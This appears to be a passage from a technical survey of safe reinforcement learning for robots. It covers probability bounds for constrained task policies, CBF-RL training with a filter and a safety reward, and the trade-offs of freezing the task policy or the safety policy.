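$$\pi_{\text{task}}(a \mid s) \le \alpha\,\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every state and action}$$

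No action may become more than $\alpha$ times as likely as before. Over an episode of $T$ steps, no sequence of events can then become more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely, and this includes every sequence that ends in a violation. If the safe policy's chance of a violation is at most $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$, the new policy's chance is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{task}} = \epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}$$

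This holds without a model of the environment, as long as the environment's physics and starting states stay the same. At each step, the system replaces the task policy's action distribution with the nearest one that stays within the limit.

The bound grows exponentially with the episode length $T$. Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had at most 21 steps to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They had reduced the control rate tenfold to keep $T$ small. From about 10,000 episodes, they estimated $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ at 0.9%. The bound is then about 10% at $\alpha = 1.12$ and 100%, which is useless, at around $\alpha = 1.25$. With the same $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound would exceed 100% even at $\alpha = 1.005$. With the bound at 10%, the robot reached its goal only 2.1% sooner than under the safe policy.

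The bound is very pessimistic, though. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.25, the estimated violation rate in test episodes was at most about 2.5%. The experiments also compared a fixed task policy with an adapted one at $\alpha = 100$, far beyond the range where the bound is meaningful. A task policy trained separately, with no regard for the hazard, reached the goal in 11.3 steps on average, but its typical path crossed the hazard and violations rose steeply. A task policy trained under the limit took 12.0 steps and kept its violation rate at about the earlier level. The safe policy took 14.0 steps.

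### Training safety into the task policy

An alternative to freezing the task policy is to train it to be safe enough to work without a filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues do this with a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from danger and limits how fast it may approach an obstacle, in proportion to the remaining distance. For example, if a robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, it may approach at only 0.5 metres per second from half a metre away.

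During training, a filter reduces any proposed velocity that breaks the limit. The reward also penalizes proposals that break it and proposals that differ from the filtered velocity. The task policy experiences the corrected movement and learns to make the correction itself. The researchers tested each part on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random environments:

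| Training | Success with a filter in deployment | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

After the filter was removed, a policy trained with it but without the safety reward did worse than a policy that never had a filter. This confirms the concern from the section on reuse that a policy protected during training may be unable to act safely on its own.

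The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance, so the safety reward seems to account for most of what the policy learned. The filter helped more under random disturbances to the robot's movement. There, training with both the filter and the reward gave 91.7% when the policy ran without a filter, while training with the reward alone gave 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training.

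On a real humanoid robot, the policy avoided obstacles even when the operator steered straight at them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps on which an ordinary policy stumbled. These were demonstrations without failure counts. The policy ran without a filter, which the researchers consider an advantage because a filter relies on position estimates that are noisy on real hardware. In simulation, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, so the approach is better suited to robots that can't run a reliable filter.

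### Reasons to freeze the task policy anyway

The most practical reason to freeze the task policy is that it saves training time. For most objects, Chuang and colleagues could train the hand's filter in about a seventh of the time needed to retrain its task policy. Sometimes retraining isn't possible because the task policy is a supplier's product, a hand-written controller or a person at the controls, as in Schaff and Walter's experiments. Even with full access to the weights, a team may lack the original simulator or reward. A safety policy needs only the task policy's proposed actions and a hazard signal.

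Freezing the task policy also lets engineers switch the safety policy off and get exactly the behavior they tested. With the safety policy on, they can log every correction to see where the two policies disagree. The earlier tests are most useful when the safety policy rarely intervenes. The hand's filter makes small corrections at nearly every step, so earlier tests of the hand's task policy are a weaker guide to the combined system.

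Keeping safety in separate weights protects it from later task training. When one network learns both, training it on a new task can erase some of its caution. Yu and colleagues suggest this forgetting as one reason violation rates sometimes drifted around the target during their training. This is a reason to freeze the safety policy, but the task policy could still keep learning. In *FAITH*, a new task policy trained under a finished, fixed filter reached a return of 18.46 on Car-Circle, close to the original pair's 19.20, with no violations.

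As a compromise, that result suggests freezing the task policy while the safety policy trains, then freezing the safety policy while the task policy adapts to it. The task policy can then learn to choose the safe route from the start, much as in *Turning Safety into Competence*. But if the filter wrongly allows a dangerous action that earns high reward, as in the shortcut example, the task policy can also learn to exploit that error. A frozen task policy may exploit it by accident, but it can't learn to do so.
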